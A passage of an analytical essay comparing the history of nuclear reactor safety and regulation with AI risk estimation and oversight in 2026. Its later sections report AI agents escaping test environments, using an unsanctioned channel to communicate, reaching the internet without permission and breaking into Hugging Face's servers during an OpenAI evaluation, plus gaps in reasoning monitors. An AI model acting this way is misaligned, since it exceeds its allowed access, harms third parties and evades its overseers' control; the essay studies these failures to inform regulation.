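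In January 1979 the NRC's chairman, Hendrie (1979), sent Congress a statement accepting these findings. The NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it did not consider the overall risk figure reliable. It continued to support the method, but told its staff to attach the panel's criticism to any copy of WASH-1400 they sent out.

WASH-1400 was more useful for ranking dangers than for measuring them. It found that small leaks, human errors and routine disturbances that force a shutdown contributed a good deal to the risk. Lewis and colleagues complained that the NRC's research and regulation did not reflect this finding. Six months later, a routine disturbance, a small leak through a stuck valve and a human error together ruined the core at Three Mile Island.

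### Predicted and observed accidents

WASH-1400 estimated one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years. The world's power reactors have now run for a little over 20,000 reactor-years, so at that rate we would expect about one core melt. If core melts are independent, the Poisson formula with an expected number of one gives the chance of exactly *k* core melts as e^(−1)/*k*!, which is 36.8 per cent for none, 36.8 per cent for one, 18.4 per cent for two and 8 per cent for three or more.

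Three well-known accidents at power stations have involved core melts: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima in Japan, where a tsunami knocked out the cooling in 2011. If WASH-1400's estimate were right, the chance of three or more such accidents would be 8 per cent, which is low but not low enough for most statisticians to reject the estimate. However, three reactors melted down at Fukushima, so five reactors were ruined in all. The chance of five or more is only 0.4 per cent, and by that count the estimate looks badly wrong.

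The formula applies only to independent events, and the same tsunami caused all three Fukushima meltdowns. Counting accidents rather than meltdowns is therefore the fairer statistical test. But WASH-1400 stated its rate per reactor, and people living near a plant have reason to care how many of its cores melt. A calculation that treats reactors one at a time leaves out events that can affect several at once, which is the shared cable problem on the scale of a whole power station.

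Even three accidents are compatible with a wide range of accident rates. A standard 90 per cent confidence interval runs from about one accident in 24,000 reactor-years to one in 2,600. WASH-1400's estimate lies within that interval, near the low end.

Strictly speaking, most of this record doesn't test WASH-1400. The study covered American light-water reactors, not the graphite-moderated RBMK at Chernobyl. Fukushima's reactors were a General Electric design similar to one that Rasmussen's team had analysed, but their coastal site, sea walls and regulators were Japanese. The study also warned against applying its rate to reactors built later, since designs would improve.

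Only Three Mile Island remains, and how well WASH-1400's estimate fits it depends on when the count stops. American light-water reactors had run for about 200 reactor-years by 1975 and perhaps 400 by March 1979. At WASH-1400's rate, the chance of a core melt by March 1979 was about 2 per cent. The reactors have now run for something like 5,000 reactor-years, which raises the chance of at least one core melt to about 22 per cent, so the accident is unremarkable over that period. Stopping the count just after the accident makes the study look worse than it should, but the longer count includes decades in which the industry had changed its equipment and training because of the accident.

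Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argued that WASH-1400 had most likely overestimated the risk by a factor of 12. That is harder to believe, because if that factor applied to the core-melt rate, the chance of an American core melt by March 1979 would have been about one in 600. A later NRC study reported that operation and further analysis had uncovered kinds of failure that were less well recognised in WASH-1400, including leaking seals on coolant pumps. The study advised caution about any estimate below one in 100,000 per reactor-year.

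The order boom supports the institutional explanation in one respect. Four competing manufacturers sold plants far larger than any in operation, and both private utilities and a federal agency bought them, so replacing a few executives would probably have changed little. It's less clear that the early scale-up caused accidents. Three Mile Island's second reactor had a capacity of about 900 megawatts and had been in commercial service for only three months when its accident happened, but a stuck valve and a missing gauge could have ruined a smaller core too. Most of the other large plants from the boom ran for decades without melting down. The hurry did increase the amount of radioactive material an accident could release, and it meant regulators were approving designs that nobody could check against operating experience.

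### Larger models

AI developers extrapolate too. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes predicting some of GPT-4's results, such as how well it would guess the next fragment of a text, from models trained with no more than a thousandth of the computation. But OpenAI added that some abilities remained hard to predict, and those are the ones that matter for safety. Developers can't tell from a low error rate in guessing text whether a model can break into a computer network. The designers of Browns Ferry could at least calculate how much radioactive material the larger core would contain.

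The jumps in scale are also much bigger in AI. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2024 that the computing used to train frontier models had been growing four- to fivefold a year. At the lower rate, it would grow about 4,000-fold in six years, the time between Oyster Creek's order and its start-up. More computing doesn't mean proportionally more danger, and nobody knows how to calculate how much danger a given increase adds.

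METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures something closer to what models can do. It records how long skilled people need to complete various tasks, mostly in software. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task that it completes half the time. METR reported in November 2026 that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. The best public models had reached 27 hours on its newer tasks, compared with about an hour for the best models of March 2025. The tasks have changed since then, and a safety system would need to succeed far more than half the time. Still, if a company spends six months studying how customers use an agent, newer agents may be able to handle tasks three times as long by the time it finishes.

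Spending has also run ahead of experience. Fortune reported that Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion in future commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, in a securities filing in November 2026. Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, so the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at that rate. Revenue has been growing very quickly, and the company may have judged its needs well. But a developer with bills of that size needs its next models to sell well, and a long delay for safety testing becomes expensive even if every manager favours it. Anthropic also lacks the other businesses, such as turbines and light bulbs, that allowed the turnkey manufacturers to absorb their losses.

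### What to count in AI

The reactor-year works as a unit because a reactor does much the same thing from one year to the next. A year of one AI model's operation could cover a thousand tasks or a billion. Counting tasks would be better, but correcting a spelling mistake and managing a hospital's computers offer very different opportunities for harm. The model may also change before anyone has collected enough data.

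The choice of unit can determine the conclusion, as it does with Fukushima. Suppose that developers have released 50 frontier models, which together have completed ten billion tasks without causing a catastrophe. If each task carries a separate risk, the 3/*N* rule gives an upper limit of three in ten billion on the chance of catastrophe per task. But the danger may be a flaw in a particular model, which would affect every copy of it at once. There are then only 50 trials, and the same record cannot rule out a 6 per cent chance of catastrophe with each new model. For loss of control, counting models seems closer to what people fear than counting tasks.

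Some researchers have tried to put numbers on AI risk anyway. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), divided the danger that AI systems permanently disempower humanity by 2070 into six steps, and estimated the chance of each given the ones before:

| Step | Carlsmith's estimate |
|---|---|
| Advanced AI that can plan and act becomes feasible | 65% |
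| People have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than dangerous but attractive ones | 40% |
| Some of the systems seek power in harmful ways | 65% |
| This grows until humanity loses power permanently | 40% |
| The loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying them gives about 5 per cent. Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent.

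The arithmetic is the same as for one branch of an event tree, but Rasmussen had some records of failed pumps and valves, while Carlsmith had only his own judgement. Raising each of the first five estimates by ten percentage points increases the result from 5 per cent to 12 per cent, and few people could say with confidence which set of numbers is better. Setting out the steps is still useful because two people who disagree about the total can find out whether they disagree about the technology or about the people who will use it.

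Misuse is somewhat easier to estimate because criminals were attacking computers long before they had AI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) starts with a specific scenario, such as a type of cyberattack, and divides it into quantities like the number of attackers and their chance of success. It estimates each quantity without AI, then uses test results and expert judgement to estimate how much a given model would change it. The result can be, for example, the chance that yearly losses exceed a certain sum.

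The weak point is inferring the risk of attacks from test results. Experts have to judge how much more a model with a better test score would help a real criminal, and they have few cases to learn from. If several experts misread a test in the same way, averaging their answers won't correct the error. The Lewis panel's advice suits this work well. It recommended using the method to compare dangers and find the important ones, stating the uncertainty, and not relying on the total risk estimate.

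### How quickly mistakes can be corrected

A utility that ordered a reactor in 1966 waited years to learn how well it worked, and by then other utilities had ordered dozens more. If the design had a flaw, engineers had to modify a finished concrete plant, with radioactive parts if it had already started up. They could not shrink the core or replace the containment at a reasonable price.

AI developers find out about faults much sooner than reactor builders do. They train a model in weeks or months and may have millions of people using it within days of release. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Opus 4.1 in August and Opus 4.5 in November, and each release was a chance to correct faults in the one before. A company can also withdraw a model from its own servers within hours. This speed is a large advantage when errors are common and visible.

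Replacing models frequently helps much less with rare or slow failures. A flaw that appears once in a billion tasks may not show up before the company replaces the model, and the next model may have it too. Some harms also take longer to appear than a model stays on the market. If programmers gradually lose the ability to check an agent's work, a company won't discover this in the three months between releases.

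The AI industry may be able to replace a model in an afternoon, but withdrawing a model doesn't undo what it has already done, and a company can't make stolen data secret again. The industry may also be unable to afford to stop using similar models, because data centres, like power stations, take years to build and pay for.

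## Regulators that also promote the industry

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required the AEC both to judge whether a reactor was safe enough to build and "to encourage widespread participation" in peaceful atomic energy, an arrangement usually called a dual mandate.

The two duties did not always conflict, because a bad accident would have hurt the industry too. They conflicted when nobody yet knew whether a design was safe and finding out would delay a project. Commissioner Willard Libby said in 1955 that "our great hazard" was that unnecessary regulation would kill nuclear power before it got started. Walker thinks the AEC considered development more urgent than safety, but never more important. Its officials more readily assumed that someone would resolve a safety question than that someone would build a reactor.

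### The Fermi permit

In January 1956 a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build a reactor at Lagoona Beach, Michigan, within thirty miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The plant, later named after Enrico Fermi, was to be a fast breeder, a type that engineers understood much less well than light-water reactors. The core of a small experimental breeder in Idaho had partly melted two months earlier.

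The AEC's panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, studied the application and reported internally that there was "insufficient information available at this time" to be sure the reactor could run at that site without endangering the public. The committee also doubted that the utilities could settle the open questions on their schedule, and it urged the AEC to do more experiments with breeders.

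When AEC chairman Lewis Strauss testified to Congress in June 1956, a congressman suggested that the utilities had no intention of building the reactor any time soon. Strauss countered that they would break ground on 8 August and that he planned to attend the ceremony, although the AEC was still deciding whether to allow construction. The next day Commissioner Thomas Murray, while arguing for more research money, disclosed the advisers' doubts. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy asked for the advisers' report, but the AEC would share it only in confidence, and the committee refused that condition. The AEC also denied the governor of Michigan's request for the report.

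The AEC's staff were more optimistic than the outside experts because the utilities had agreed to run tests on the questions the experts had raised. On 2 August the commissioners voted three to one to grant the permit, with Murray dissenting, and inserted the word "conditional". "We are doing something that we ordinarily would not do," Commissioner Harold Vance said during the discussion. He said that waiting for reasonable assurance of safety might delay a very important programme, and that he thought the chances of resolving the questions were very good.

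Vance's reasoning was honest. He accepted the doubts and deferred them to the second stage of licensing. By then the plant would be nearly finished, and the AEC would have to choose between accepting a weak answer and writing off its own showpiece. A regulator with no reactor programme to protect would have lost much less by waiting for answers before allowing construction.

Trade unions, including the United Auto Workers, challenged the permit in court. A federal appeals court set it aside in 1960, but the Supreme Court restored it in 1961 by seven votes to two. Justice William Brennan wrote for the majority that the 1954 Act allowed the AEC to wait until the operating licence to make a definite finding on safety, and that the utilities were building at their own risk. Justice William Douglas, dissenting, called this a "light-hearted approach" to an extremely dangerous process.

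The reactor started up in 1963. On 5 October 1966 a loose piece of zirconium blocked the flow of liquid sodium that cooled the core, and some of the fuel melted. Nobody was hurt. The piece came from a lining that the designers had added late to limit the effects of a meltdown. The plant restarted in 1970 and closed permanently in 1972.

The advisers had asked for more knowledge about breeders in general and had not predicted this failure, so the melted fuel does not prove them right. A safety device caused the accident, which fits Perrow's theory at least as well as it fits the explanation that the regulator was weak. The permit is much better evidence of how the AEC made decisions than of what a stricter agency would have prevented.

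After the permit, the Joint Committee's chairman, Senator Clinton Anderson, asked his staff whether separate agencies should promote and regulate nuclear power. The staff advised against a split, mainly because they thought a purely regulatory agency would struggle to recruit qualified people. Congress instead made the AEC publish the advisory committee's reports on licence applications and hold public hearings on every reactor. The AEC disliked these reforms but accepted them in 1957 because Anderson had attached them to an insurance bill the industry badly wanted.

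A separate regulator would have answered to the same committee that criticised the AEC, and that committee also wanted reactors built quickly. Representative Chet Holifield accused Strauss of acting in a "reckless and arrogant manner", but earlier that year he had co-sponsored the bill to build six reactors as fast as possible.

### The dispute over emergency cooling

Containment buildings might not hold in the largest new plants, so the public's protection depended heavily on the emergency core cooling system, which floods the core with water after a pipe breaks. The AEC had little experimental evidence that this system would work. It had been planning a test reactor in Idaho since the early 1960s, but the project suffered from weak management and a change of design. The AEC also moved money from the project and other safety research on existing reactor types to fast breeder development,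 and its advisers and regulatory staff complained. Because of the dual mandate, the same commissioners decided how much to spend on developing a new kind of reactor and on checking the kind that utilities were already building.

In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho ran small preliminary tests. They heated a model core electrically, let its cooling water escape through a break, and then injected emergency water. High steam pressure kept this water out of the core, and about 90 per cent of it ran out through the break.

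The model core was nine inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor, and its water channels were different, so nobody could conclude from the tests that the system in a real plant would fail. But the result surprised the researchers, which cast doubt on their methods for predicting such accidents. The AEC was relying partly on those methods to license large plants.

The news came at a bad time for the AEC. Utilities were short of power and wanted faster licensing, and AEC chairman Glenn Seaborg was asking President Nixon to support the breeder reactor. The AEC tried to keep the results from the public and withheld information from the Joint Committee. In June 1971, before its task force had finished studying the problem, it published "interim acceptance criteria" for emergency cooling. These effectively limited the heat a reactor could generate, so some plants would have to run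 at lower power. The AEC was therefore willing to impose costs on the industry, but it was in too much of a hurry to study the uncertainties first.

The Union of Concerned Scientists, founded in 1969, called the criteria "operationally vague and meaningless", and scientists at the AEC's own laboratories shared some of its reservations. The AEC then held public hearings, hoping to settle the matter for every plant at once. The hearings began in early 1972, took 135 days over a year and a half, and produced a transcript of more than 22,000 pages. Walker describes the changes in the final rule as small but important. One lowered the maximum temperature allowed for the fuel's cladding in a calculated accident from 2,300 to 2,200 °F (1,260 to 1,204 °C).

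In December 1978, the long-delayed Idaho reactor simulated a large pipe break with nuclear fuel, and the fuel stayed cooler than the calculations had predicted. The AEC had probably been right about emergency cooling, but it could not have known this in 1971, partly because it had neglected the experiment needed to find out. By then its reassurances also gave the public little information, because people learn nothing from an agency calling reactors safe if it would do so whether or not they were.

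### Splitting the AEC, and the Japanese case

James Schlesinger, who replaced Seaborg in 1971, told an industry meeting that the AEC's role was now to act as "a referee serving the public interest", but the law still required him to promote nuclear power. In 1974 Congress split the two roles, giving regulation to the new NRC and development to the Energy Research and Development Administration. Critics of the AEC supported the split because they wanted a stricter regulator, while Nixon, facing an oil embargo, wanted an agency that could concentrate on licensing and presumably do it faster.

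The NRC inherited the AEC's regulatory staff, its rules and many half-built plants. After Three Mile Island, a presidential commission led by the mathematician John Kemeny found that some of the old promotional attitude still influenced the NRC's work. Presidents can also bring promotion back without merging agencies. The 2025 reform of the NRC did this by pressing it to license plants faster.

Japan only partly separated nuclear regulation from promotion. In 1978 it set up a Nuclear Safety Commission separate from the body that planned nuclear development, and in 2001 it created the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) to regulate nuclear plants. But NISA was part of the economy ministry, which promoted nuclear power, and officials moved between the agency and the rest of the ministry.

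After the Fukushima disaster of 2011, the Diet, Japan's parliament, appointed an independent commission under the physician Kiyoshi Kurokawa. In its 2012 report, the commission called the accident man-made and blamed collusion among the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, TEPCO. It found regulatory capture, meaning the regulators had come to serve the industry they oversaw. For example, they had told operators they did not need to plan for a long loss of all electrical power, then asked them to write the justification. According to the commission, TEPCO and the regulators had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all power there.

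The commission attributed the accident to organisational and regulatory systems rather than to any individual's incompetence. Its conclusion is closer to Saarinen's thesis than that of any other official inquiry into a nuclear accident.

NISA was not a test of the American remedy of separating the regulator from the promoter, because it sat inside the ministry that promoted nuclear power. But the Nuclear Safety Commission, which was outside the ministry and had only an advisory role, gave way too. The Diet's commission also found that the regulators knew less than the companies did, and a regulator that has to ask a company how its plant works depends on that company even if it is outside the ministry. In 2012 Japan replaced both bodies with a Nuclear Regulation Authority outside the economy ministry, and restricted its staff from moving back to agencies that promote nuclear power. Separation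 looks necessary, but a regulator also needs its own experts and the power to give orders.

### American federal oversight of AI

As of December 2026, no federal agency in the United States has a statutory duty to decide whether a frontier model is safe enough to release. The main civilian testing unit is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025 and is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. CAISI evaluates models for dangers such as helping people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. The Commerce Department also assigned it to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

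CAISI has a dual mandate of a sort, but it has no licensing decisions that a duty to promote the industry could distort, and it relies on companies' consent. EY, a consultancy, notes that on 5 May 2026 the US government announced agreements with several leading developers for access to their models before release. Britain's AI Security Institute, set up in 2023, also began without statutory powers.

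On his first day back in office, President Trump revoked his predecessor's AI order, which placed requirements on developers. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* describes his order of 2 June 2026 as a full circle because it brought back government review in voluntary form. In the order's opening section (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026), Trump refuses to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation", much the same worry that Libby had in 1955.

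The order applies to "covered frontier models", which the director of the National Security Agency identifies by their ability to attack or defend computer systems. A model that was poor at hacking but good at deceiving its operators might not qualify. The voluntary review of up to 30 days would take place before a developer released a covered model to "other trusted partners" or the public. The order does not name CAISI. Section 3(c) rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licensing system, and a developer can decline to take part without violating the order.

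But ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models by using export controls, which are meant to keep sensitive technology from foreign users. Customers regained access on 1 July. OpenAI also limited its first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, a legal publication, calls the result a de facto licensing system.

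AI developers face a strange kind of licensing, under a power designed for another purpose and with no published standard by which the public can judge its use. A utility that wanted a reactor in 1956 knew what it had to submit and who would decide, and after 1957 the public could read the advisers' report. Basu calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a "MAGA bogeyman", meaning a figure the president's supporters love to attack. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump. Neither fact shows that politics influenced how officials treated the two companies, but without public criteria nobody can show that it didn't.

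### The White House Accord and the bills in Congress

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that models had got out of test environments or into other organisations' systems. The White House responded with the voluntary accord of 29 September, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of checks:

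1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and in use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and companies should make sure their models do not break into systems.
2. A separate internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
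4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of them.

The layers are sensible, and the fourth could get bad news past a chief executive who does not want to hear it. But all the reports go to the company's own board, and the accord does not require any to go to a government agency with the power to act on them. Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no means of enforcement. When reporters asked why the companies should be trusted to regulate themselves, Trump answered, "Because they're outstanding people," according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). Under an institutional theory of risk, whether they are outstanding people would be irrelevant.

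The accord has defenders outside the government. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls it in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, but says it leaves questions unanswered. The White House has begun to follow up on the accord. Its new "SI Force" (for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI) has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

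On the day of the accord, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked the Senate to pass a bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that any one senator can block. The bill would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with power to set enforceable technical standards. Developers would have had to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release and report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours for incidents that posed an imminent threat to national security.

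Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, objected that the bill gave too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department, and said he would prefer a role for "independent judges". He also wanted a federal law to deal with the patchwork of state rules, and he described AI as a race with China. Senator Brian Schatz, a co-sponsor, asked whether companies approaching the biggest share offerings in history would really regulate themselves rather than maximise their value.

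Both parties had been negotiating a broader bill. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) describes a proposed duty of care, under which the commerce secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. According to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), the draft would also have overridden state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models. Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026) reports that the talks had stalled by late September.

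By early December, three stronger proposals were before Congress. Hashim and colleagues write that each would set up a regulator able to test advanced models and would give the government power to block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act goes furthest by requiring approval before any release of an advanced model. None of the three would override stricter state laws.

### California and the European Union

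California has binding rules of a kind that Congress has not passed. SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The law protects employees who raise concerns, but it does not require the state to approve models. The maximum penalty for a violation is $1 million, about as much as Anthropic took in every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

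The European Union has stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models by demanding information, testing models and restricting their sale. It can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month over agents that escaped from tests and hacked other systems.

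The case may show how far the law reaches. The AI Act exempts some research and development before a product goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that the exemption covers these tests. Nuclear regulation has no such gap for power stations, because a utility needs a licence before it loads fuel. The EU has also recreated a dual mandate, because the Commission's AI Office must both enforce these rules and encourage AI development in Europe.

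### Power, expertise and independence

| Body | Power to stop a product | Source of expertise | Conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEC, 1954 to 1975 | Could refuse a permit or licence | National laboratories and outside advisers | Duty to promote nuclear power |
| NRC, from 1975 | Same as the AEC | Staff inherited from the AEC, and contracted research | No promotional duty at its founding |
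| NISA in Japan, 2001 to 2012 | Regulated plants on behalf of its ministry | Heavy reliance on operators | Part of the promoting ministry |
| CAISI | None | Own tests, on models that companies provide | Also defends American AI abroad |
| European Commission | Can restrict a model's sale | Own staff and appointed experts | Also promotes European AI |

United States law regulated nuclear power more strictly in 1954 than it regulates AI in 2026. The AEC could refuse a licence before the country had any civilian nuclear power stations, whereas AI companies released models to hundreds of millions of people before any federal agency had a comparable power. The AEC sometimes used its authority against the industry's wishes. It informally kept reactors out of city centres, and in 1971 it proposed cutting the amount of radioactivity that plants could release in normal operation by a factor of about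 100.

The AEC also had an advantage in knowledge because in the 1950s it owned the laboratories and the experimental reactors, and companies came to it for data. AI developers hold both the models and much of the expertise. Trump told reporters that it was very hard for an outsider to get into these models because "they're very complex". Anderson's staff had similarly worried about recruiting experts when they advised against splitting the AEC, but Congress created the NRC less than twenty years later.

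However, the AEC had strong legal powers and still granted the Fermi permit. American officials had much less legal authority over AI in June 2026, yet they got two leading models withdrawn within days of deciding to act. Officials' aims matter as much as their legal powers, so the dual mandate is dangerous even when those powers are strong.

### Whether early rules would fix the wrong standards

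Many people who accept that AI is dangerous still oppose regulating it now, because they think nobody knows enough to write good rules. In September, House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that an earlier House report on AI policy had been "rendered obsolete", partly by technological progress (Duball). If Congress had turned that report into law, companies might now be spending their safety budgets on outdated requirements.

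Nuclear history partly supports this argument. The emergency-cooling rule, which took 135 days of hearings, focused on the sudden loss of water through a large broken pipe. At Three Mile Island, the water escaped through a small valve, and the operators turned down the emergency cooling. Regulators and manufacturers had worked for years on large pipe breaks and had given much less attention to mundane failures like this one.

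AI rules could go wrong in the same way. SB 53 defines a frontier model by the amount of computing used to train it, so a developer that found a way to train an equally capable model with much less computing could fall outside the law.

But a government can regulate without detailed technical standards. Walker writes that reactor technology was too immature in the 1950s for universal standards covering every aspect of engineering, so the AEC judged each application separately. Warner's requirements for access to models and for incident reports would likewise make sense whatever kind of failure matters most, because officials can ask to examine a model without knowing in advance what is wrong with it.

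Judging each case separately is also risky, because it gives officials more discretion. Detailed rules may guard against the wrong accident, but they make it harder for a regulator to excuse a favoured project. Vance and his colleagues used their wide discretion over the Fermi reactor to let construction begin before the safety questions were answered. The three bills before Congress in December would put the new AI regulator in the Commerce Department, which also promotes American business.

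## Warnings that did not lead to action

Eighteen months before the accident at Three Mile Island, a relief valve stuck open at another American reactor. Engineers wrote memos explaining what could happen if the same thing occurred at full power. Managers received the memos and some replied, but the advice never reached the operators who needed it. Nobody suppressed the memos, although Saarinen counts "suppressed warning signals" among the features that nuclear power and AI share.

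A warning has to pass through five steps before it can prevent harm. Someone notices a problem and reports it. Someone, perhaps a different person, understands how serious it is. The information reaches a person with the authority to change something, and that person acts. Turner's incubation period consists largely of warnings that stopped at one of these steps. The right remedy depends on which step failed, since better instruments help people notice a problem but don't prevent a manager who understands it from keeping to the schedule.

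### The stuck valve at Davis-Besse

On 24 September 1977 the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio was running at 9 per cent of full power when it lost part of its feedwater supply. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure in the reactor's cooling system and then stuck open. The emergency pumps started, but the operators turned them off because a gauge showed plenty of water. About 20 minutes after the valve stuck, they realised what had happened and closed a second valve behind it. The reactor was new and had been running at low power, so it produced little decay heat and the fuel was not damaged.

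The gauge measured the water level in the pressuriser, a tank connected to the cooling system that holds water with a cushion of steam above it. A higher level there normally means more water in the whole system, but not when the relief valve on top of the pressuriser sticks open. The pressure then falls, water elsewhere in the system begins to boil, and the steam pushes water up into the pressuriser, so the level there rises while the reactor is losing water. Operators had been trained never to let the tank fill completely, because without the steam cushion they would lose control of the pressure. A rising level therefore led them to cut off the emergency water supply when the core needed it.

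Joseph Kelly, an engineer at the reactor's designer, Babcock & Wilcox, looked into the event and in November 1977 proposed telling operators not to turn off the emergency pumps too soon. A colleague replied that the Davis-Besse operators had responded correctly given their training. That was true, but the training assumed that pressure and water level would fall together in a leak, and the event had just contradicted that assumption.

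In February 1978 Bert Dunn, who managed Babcock & Wilcox's analysis of emergency cooling, wrote that if the plant had been at full power, it was "quite possible, perhaps probable" that the core would have been uncovered, which he called "a very serious matter". He suggested that operators keep the pumps running until they could confirm that the water was well below its boiling point. In August another manager asked a different department whether this rule could cause damage by filling the system completely with water. The question was reasonable, but nobody treated answering it as urgent, and the company had sent its customers no new instructions by March 1979.

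Carlyle Michelson, an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, reached a similar conclusion in a theoretical study of very small leaks. He warned that the pressuriser level could mislead operators, and his employer sent the analysis to Babcock & Wilcox in April 1978. An early draft had already reached the NRC, where a staff member wrote an internal memo about the misleading level in January 1978. The NRC did not pass the warning on to utilities. James Creswell, an NRC inspector, had separate concerns about Davis-Besse and similar plants. After failing for months to persuade his superiors, he took his concerns to two of the agency's commissioners on 22 March 1979.

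### Three Mile Island and the Kemeny Commission

Six days after Creswell's meeting, the relief valve stuck open on another Babcock & Wilcox reactor, this one at Three Mile Island and running at 97 per cent of full power. The emergency pumps started automatically after about two minutes. Within five minutes the operators had shut one down and reduced the flow from the other, for the same reason the Davis-Besse operators had. They did not close the second valve until two hours and 22 minutes after the accident began, about seven times as long as it had taken at Davis-Besse.

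The valve had failed at the same plant a year earlier, and the owner had responded by fitting a light in the control room that showed only whether the valve had received a signal to close. The pipe beyond the valve was also hot, a sign that steam might be flowing through it, but the operators discounted this because a valve had been leaking slightly for some time and they were used to high readings. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the operators had no way to silence the unimportant ones.

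President Jimmy Carter's commission on the Three Mile Island accident, led by John Kemeny, concluded in October 1979 that the accident would have been a minor incident if the operators had left the emergency cooling on. It also blamed poor training, confusing procedures and a badly designed control room. It found that relief valves had stuck open nine times at Babcock & Wilcox plants without the company telling its other customers. The NRC had a lot of information about operating experience but no systematic way of searching it for signs of danger.

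The commission called the fundamental problems "people-related", by which it meant the whole system that builds, runs and regulates nuclear plants, as well as individuals. Given the faults it had found, it considered an accident like this one "eventually inevitable". Within months, the industry founded its inspection body, INPO, partly to share lessons between plants.

The memos make it harder to accept Perrow's view of Three Mile Island as a normal accident, in which small failures combine in a way nobody foresaw. The valve failure, the misleading gauge reading and the decision to cut the pumps had already occurred together once, and Dunn had described what could result. The memos also support the claim that the danger came from the institutions. At least five people in three organisations noticed some part of the problem, and none of them got a warning to the control room, so replacing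 one inattentive manager would probably not have been enough.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test run by OpenAI went looking for the answers and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives OpenAI's account of what its staff knew and when.

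In late May, one of OpenAI's internal teams saw an agent communicating with others through a channel it was not supposed to use, and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about related activity. On-call staff traced the cause but decided they did not need to stop the evaluation, according to Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

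By 4 July the agents had caused an outage in one of OpenAI's internal services. The security team opened an incident the next day, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service. The company then resumed the tests. OpenAI writes that the leaders handling this incident did not know about the agents' improvised channel or understand what it meant.

OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face's servers on 11 July, ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face announced an intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI's own security alert came on 19 July, when staff began stopping the test runs, and the company made its responsibility public on 21 July. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI realised that its own agents were the attackers when it asked Hugging Face to cancel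 some credentials and learned that this had already been done.

OpenAI conceded in its technical report of 26 August that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In a blog post published the same day, it wrote "should have", admitting a mistake rather than just a missed opportunity.

A month later, The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) described a separate warning, which two employees had emailed to top executives months before the break-in. They said OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during testing. The executives answered that the tests had to move as fast as possible for the models to come out on time. A Chinese summary of the story, *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), says the two employees reported that the company added no security measures afterwards. An OpenAI spokesperson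 replied that the company takes all safety concerns seriously and has internal channels for raising them, but acknowledged that it needed to improve faster.

The emails were about roughly the right problem. OpenAI already had monitors that read its models' written reasoning. It ran them on most of its internal coding agents and many training runs, but not on the evaluations that led to the break-in.

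| Step | Davis-Besse memos | Signs seen at OpenAI, May to July | OpenAI employees' emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticed | Yes | Yes, by a team and later by a monitoring tool | Yes |
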